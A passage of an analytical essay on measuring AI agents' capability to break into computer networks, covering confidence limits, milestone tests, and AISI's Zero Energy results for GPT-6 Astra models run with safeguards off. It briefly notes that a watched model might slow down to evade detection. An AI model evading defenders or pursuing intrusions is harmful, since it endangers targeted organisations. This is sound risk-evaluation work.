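An evaluator can measure the reset rule by causing failures on purpose, such as shutting down one agent after the second milestone or setting off an alarm, and seeing where the rest of the team resumes. Repeating this at every milestone, with the defender running, would show which failures erase which milestones. Until someone does this, the cautious assumption is that failures erase no progress, even though the "Implement paper" record would then cover only 10 step attempts.

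### Prepared states, learning and hidden causes

Even if the reset rule is established, the model also depends on the assumption that the team's chance of passing a step is never higher in the real world than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that milestone tests don't check this assumption.

A prepared starting state can differ from the one agents would reach by themselves. Agents that have broken into a network know things about it that a short summary leaves out, so a test that starts from the summary may underestimate them. It may also overestimate them if, by that point, the defender would have been suspicious and the connection unreliable. In a team test, each member should start with only what it would have known, because giving all four agents the same briefing removes their need to communicate.

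Starting from real saved states avoids much of this. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for single computer-using agents that saves the workspace and the agent's record of its work whenever the agent passes a milestone, then starts the next milestone from there. Engineers who study rare network failures similarly restart simulations from states that earlier simulations reached. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) notes that the resulting product is unbiased under ideal independent sampling. But if no agent ever passes the first milestone, the evaluator has to prepare the starting state for the second by hand, and these are the cases where the method is most needed.

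Learning between attempts can also make the tests misleading. Suppose the server password is one of 20 that the agents have found, and they can try one per attempt. Each test in which they start with no memory of earlier attempts gives them a 5% chance. If the chance stayed at 5%, they would get in within 20 attempts 64% of the time, but a team that remembers which passwords failed is certain to get in within 20.

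Multiplying the success probabilities of individual steps gives the least accurate estimate of full success when the steps share a hidden cause. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme two-step example in which one hidden condition decides every attempt in a campaign. If that condition holds with probability r, each step succeeds with probability r and so does the whole chain, but multiplying the two step probabilities gives r².

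The condition could be an administrator who uses one weak password everywhere. Suppose the evaluator runs each of the 40 tests on a different, randomly chosen network. If 8.8% of networks have such an administrator, all 40 tests fail 2.5% of the time, so a record of 40 failures doesn't rule this out. The chance of completing all four steps on a random network is then 8.8% rather than 0.006%, almost 1,500 times higher. The risk from the 185 attempts is also 8.8%, not the supposed maximum of 1%. In this extreme case, splitting the task into milestones has no advantage over 40 full runs.

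Weaker shared conditions also tend to make the product too low. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that all attempts are more likely to succeed under such conditions than if they were independent, and passing every milestone likewise requires every step to succeed.

The effect can be strong in practice. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent tried each of 128 tasks eight times and failed every time on 83 of them. If all the tasks had been equally hard, we would expect about 23 such tasks. However, these were repeated attempts at whole tasks, not steps in a chain.

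An evaluator can look for such problems by weakening the target until the team sometimes completes the whole task, then comparing the product of the step success rates with the share of full runs that succeed, as Højmark and colleagues did. If the team succeeds in 20% of full runs but the product is 2%, either success at different steps has a shared cause or the agents have found another route, and the product for the real target is probably too low as well. If the two figures agree, that is only weak evidence that the estimate for the real target is sound, because a shared cause might exist only in the harder target.

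## Reading a result as risk

Whether an evaluator estimates a success rate from full runs or from milestones, the figure describes a test network. The harm that agents could do elsewhere also depends on things the test may have left out, such as how many people would use them and whether anyone would notice. An evaluator can get from a test record to an estimate of risk in five steps (p again means the chance of completing a whole run, not one step of it):

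1. State the record and the conditions behind it.
2. Put an interval on p.
3. Convert both ends of the interval to the campaign that matters, for example at least one success in ten attempts.
4. Adjust for detection and for anything else that the test left out.
5. Multiply by the number of actors, the attempts each would make and the harm per success.

AISI's results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network, show how much each step can change the conclusion. These results are for single agents, but the arithmetic is the same for a team.

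### The Zero Energy record

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the network in every run they completed, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, after an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. Mathur gives no count for Sol, so the calculations below assume 12 failed runs, to match GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs.

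If AISI had counted the lost run as a failure, the 95% lower confidence limit on GPT-6 Astra's success rate would have fallen from 76% to 66%. Leaving the run out is reasonable because the model didn't cause the problem, but readers can check that only if the evaluator reports the run.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In the task described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, each model started on an attack machine with access to the network but no login details for the company's systems. It had to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password for the research department. AISI hadn't planted a route for the models to find, so they had to do their own security research and build or repair their own tools.

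Several conditions of the test probably affected the success rate, and they don't all push it the same way:

| Condition | Likely effect on the measured success rate |
| --- | --- |
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Higher than for the public versions |
| A router fault let the models reach protected internal services from the start | Higher than AISI intended |
| The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team | Higher than against a company that responds |
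| Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, was off | Higher |
| The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards | Higher than against an up-to-date network |
| The models had no internet access | Probably lower, since attackers can look things up |
| No human helped, and AISI may not have used the best tools or a large enough budget | Lower than a skilled attacker might achieve |
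| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear |

In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This fairly describes the models' skill, because someone else might get better results from them. But attacks on real companies could succeed less often than the measured rate, because those companies may have a security team and no faulty router.

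### Twelve successes in twelve runs

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts, which supports a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all ten of ten attempts only about 8% of the time. Someone who treated the 12 successes as a guarantee could therefore badly overestimate the chance of completing an operation that has to work every time.

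The 78% also applies only to Zero Energy. AISI ran the model 12 times on that one network, so the runs provide only one data point on how many other networks the model could break into. Even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all company networks, finding that the model always breaks into it would support only the claim that the same is true of at least 5% of them.

GPT-6 Astra's results elsewhere show that a model can succeed every time on one target and still fail on many others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a suite that tests models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the suite's Hard challenges and none of its Elite ones.

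Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against taking the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks without help. The 12 runs were all on one network, so they can't measure how large that share is.

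More runs on this network would be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so another 47 would cost roughly $7,900, and if they all succeeded, the lower limit would rise from 78% to 95%. Running the model once on each of 47 different networks would be far more informative about companies in general, but building those networks would be expensive, because AISI needed five months to design, build and secure this one.

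Success rates also can't show improvement once a model succeeds on every run. The two Astra models have nearly the same interval, although GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. With a 24-hour limit on each run, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half the time, and an evaluator would have seen a large difference between the two.

### What Sol's failures leave open

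Twelve failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 22%. At that rate, a model has a 92% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. So if Sol failed 12 times, it could still be likely to succeed at least once in a ten-attempt campaign, and even more likely in a longer one.

The upper limit is pessimistic, but much lower rates lead to a similar problem. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 54% chance of failing 12 runs in a row. It would also have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 99.4% chance in 100 attempts.

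The same 24 runs are strong evidence of progress between the models, though only weak evidence that Sol is safe. If Sol's rate is at most 22% and GPT-6.2 Astra's is at least 78%, the newer model is clearly better at this task, and luck can't plausibly explain the difference.

Sol can also succeed at some difficult hacking tasks, which a reader who saw only its failures on Zero Energy would miss. In Irregular's tests, it succeeded on 17% of the Hard challenges in FrontierCyber and averaged 27% on CyScenarioBench, the set of multistage cyber operations.

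A score of zero can also change without the release of a new model. No model had solved Cooling Tower, an earlier AISI network, until AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in development) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator who had written that Mythos Preview couldn't solve it would have had to withdraw that claim, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

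A budget that is too small can also produce a score of zero. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable agents appear and how hard a task they can solve. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its runs early, unless the model had found a way to use fewer tokens.

Expert judgement wasn't a safe substitute for more runs here. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network.

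### Solved at least once

The opposite mistake is to read any-of-K success as reliability. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges (91%) in a third suite at least once, which is easy to mistake for a success rate per attempt.

With ten attempts per challenge and a 20% chance of success on each attempt, the model would solve about 89% of the challenges at least once, while failing four out of five attempts.

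For CyScenarioBench, Irregular instead gives GPT-6 Astra's average, 59%. The gap between 59% and 91% doesn't measure the model's consistency, because the figures come from different challenges and different counting rules.

The 92% for Sol can be misread in the same way. It is the highest chance of at least one success in ten tries that is consistent with the assumed record, and it corresponds to a success rate of at most 22% per try.

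### Getting in and staying unnoticed

The router fault changes what the Zero Energy figure can represent. Mathur quotes AISI's statement that the models started "from a position of assumed compromise", which in security testing means that the attacker already has some access to the target system. The measured p is therefore the chance of completing the attack after gaining that access. To estimate the chance of a complete attack, an evaluator has to multiply p by the chance of gaining access.

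Suppose an attacker can get a foothold in 2% of companies and tries 50 of them. If p is between 78% and 100%, the chance of at least one complete break-in is between 54% and 64%. If the attacker can get a foothold in only 0.2% of companies, the chance is between 7.5% and 9.5%. In this example, the chance of getting a foothold, which the test didn't measure, affects the risk much more than the uncertainty left by having only 12 runs.

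Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that getting in and finishing the attack are independent. They may well be related, since a company that leaves an old server open to the internet probably neglects other parts of its security. The companies an attacker can enter would then be easier to take over than the average company, and a p measured on a typical network would be too low for them.

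AISI plans to test future versions of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. The difference between the two success rates would show how much of an obstacle the outer defences are.

Detection is harder to add afterwards. If an alarm ends the campaign, the chance of ever succeeding is p/(p + d), but Zero Energy had no security team, so nobody measured d. AISI's earlier networks had the same gap. Models faced no penalty there for actions that would trigger alerts, according to a statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Such a test gives a model no incentive to avoid alerts, so even its alert logs may not show how it would behave if alerts had consequences.

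An evaluator can still work out how good the defenders would have to be. Suppose they have a fixed chance each hour of noticing the attack and stopping it, and that the model would otherwise always succeed. For runs of median length, the chance of finishing is then:

| Defenders' chance of stopping the attack, per hour | GPT-6.2 Astra (15.4 hours) | GPT-6 Astra (42.6 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 86% | 65% |
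| 5% | 45% | 11% |
| 20% | 3% | 0.007% |

Two models that succeed in every run on an undefended network could thus differ fourfold against a moderately good security team, only because one works faster. Real detection is less regular, since some steps are easier to notice than others and a model that knows people are watching might slow down to avoid being caught. But the calculation shows why an evaluator should report how long each run took, even when every run succeeds.

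A strong defence at each company would not make the attack harmless either. If an attacker using GPT-6.2 Astra had a foothold in 30 similar companies and an independent 3% chance of success at each, the chance of at least one success would be about 60%.

Until someone tests the models against a live security team, an evaluator can only guess how much to lower a result to account for missing defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, adding AI defenders made no difference on one network and stopped the attackers entirely on others, so no single correction would suit every target. For now, an evaluator should report results for a range of detection rates rather than for just one.

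### From one attacker to many

All the campaign figures so far describe one attacker. Suppose 20 groups each make 50 attempts a year, with p = 1%. A single group has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Across all 1,000 attempts, at least one success is almost certain, and it would still be almost certain if the agents became much more capable:

| p | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes | Expected damage at $1 million each |
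| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 63% | 1 | $1 million |
| 1% | 99.996% | 10 | $10 million |
| 5% | practically 100% | 50 | $50 million |
| 20% | practically 100% | 200 | $200 million |

Below the first row, any-of-K success is no longer informative. A government that asked only whether any attack would succeed would get the same answer for a year with 10 break-ins as for a year with 200. It could still use the expected number of break-ins to tell a nuisance from an emergency.

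If the attempts are independent, the number of successes at p = 1% would be between 4 and 17 in about 98% of years. But suppose all 20 groups rely on the same undiscovered flaw, which has a 1% chance of being in all of their targets and is otherwise in none. The expected number of successes is still 10, but there is now a 99% chance of no successes that year and a 1% chance of a thousand. Planning for ten would be a mistake either way. Evaluators who report an expected number should therefore also say what the attempts have in common.

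The price of a run affects how many attempts each group can make. At the median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 23 runs of GPT-6 Astra or 59 of GPT-6.2 Astra. Using GPT-6.2 Astra instead would therefore multiply the expected number of successes by about two and a half, even if p stayed the same.

The number of groups can change as well. The public versions of both Astra models have safeguards that AISI switched off for its tests, so at present the Zero Energy results apply mainly to people who can get around those safeguards. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh gives a similar lag and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. If that raised the number of capable groups from 2 to 20, the expected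 number of successes would rise tenfold, even though the test results would be the same.

### How uncertain the final figure is

The yearly-damage model by Murray and colleagues carries out this last step with four inputs. A test such as Zero Energy can supply the probability of success, and its costs and run times give some evidence about the number of attempts. The other two, the number of attackers and the harm per success, have to come from crime statistics or from experts, who may disagree widely.

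Errors in the four inputs also multiply. The example with 20 groups, 50 attempts each, p = 1% and $1 million per success gives $10 million a year. If all four inputs are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as $0.6 million or as high as $160 million.

Such a coincidence is unlikely if the errors are independent. If each factor of two is treated as a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale, the interval for yearly damage is about $2.5 million to $40 million, a 16-fold range.

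If the evaluator ran the agents enough times to know p exactly, the interval would shrink only to about $3 million to $33 million, because the other three inputs would be as uncertain as before. Past a certain point, an evaluator can improve the risk estimate more by learning about attackers and damage than by paying for more runs.

A model that has been tested only a few times and failed every time is still far from that point. Zero successes in 12 attempts is consistent with anything from zero to about 220 expected successes in 1,000 attempts, and research on attackers won't narrow that range.

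A wide interval can still be enough for a decision. A regulator who would accept $50 million of expected damage a year could approve a system whose interval ends at $40 million. One who would accept only $10 million couldn't decide on the same evidence, because that limit falls inside the interval. Comparing an interval with a limit doesn't require the risk model to be as precise as relying on its middle estimate does.

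Writing out the calculation also makes it easier to see where people disagree. Two people who agree that p is at least 78% on Zero Energy may still disagree about the danger because one expects two capable groups and the other expects 200, and more test runs wouldn't settle that.

### A reporting template

Most published results leave out at least one of the things needed for these steps. A report that filled in the following rows would let readers do their own conversion, for their own threat:

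| What to report | Example: GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
| --- | --- |
| System | One agent, safeguards off, no human help |
| Target and starting point | One simulated company network, with unintended access to internal services but no login details |
| Defender | Automated protection, no security team |
| Cost and time per run | Median $168 and 15.4 hours |
| Success rule | Recover the hash of the research administrator's password |
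| Runs started, finished and successful, for each target | 12, 12 and 12 |
| 95% limit on p | At least 78% |
| Left out of the test | Getting in from outside, detection, other networks |
| Assumed campaign | Ten attempts by one attacker |
| When to test again | After any change to the model, its tools, its budget or who can use it |

For a team, the first row also has to list the number of agents, what each one can see and how they communicate. If failures don't erase all progress, the campaign row should also state the reset rule.

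The rows on runs and on the campaign are enough to work out all three verdicts. Here they are for GPT-6.2 Astra and for a model that failed 12 times:

| Verdict | How to work it out | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guaranteed success | One failure disproves it for the plan the agents followed, and no number of successes proves it | Not established | Disproved for the plans tried |
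| Expected success rate | Successes divided by runs, with the limit on p | 100%, and at least 78% | 0%, and at most 22% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 1 − (1 − p)^10 at both ends of the interval | Practically 100% | Anywhere from 0% to 92% |

The verdicts in the last row assume that the ten attempts are independent and that nobody interrupts them. A reader who expects an attentive security team can choose a detection rate d and replace that formula with p/(p + d). A reader who expects 500 attempts can change the exponent to 500, but 12 failures then rule out nothing.
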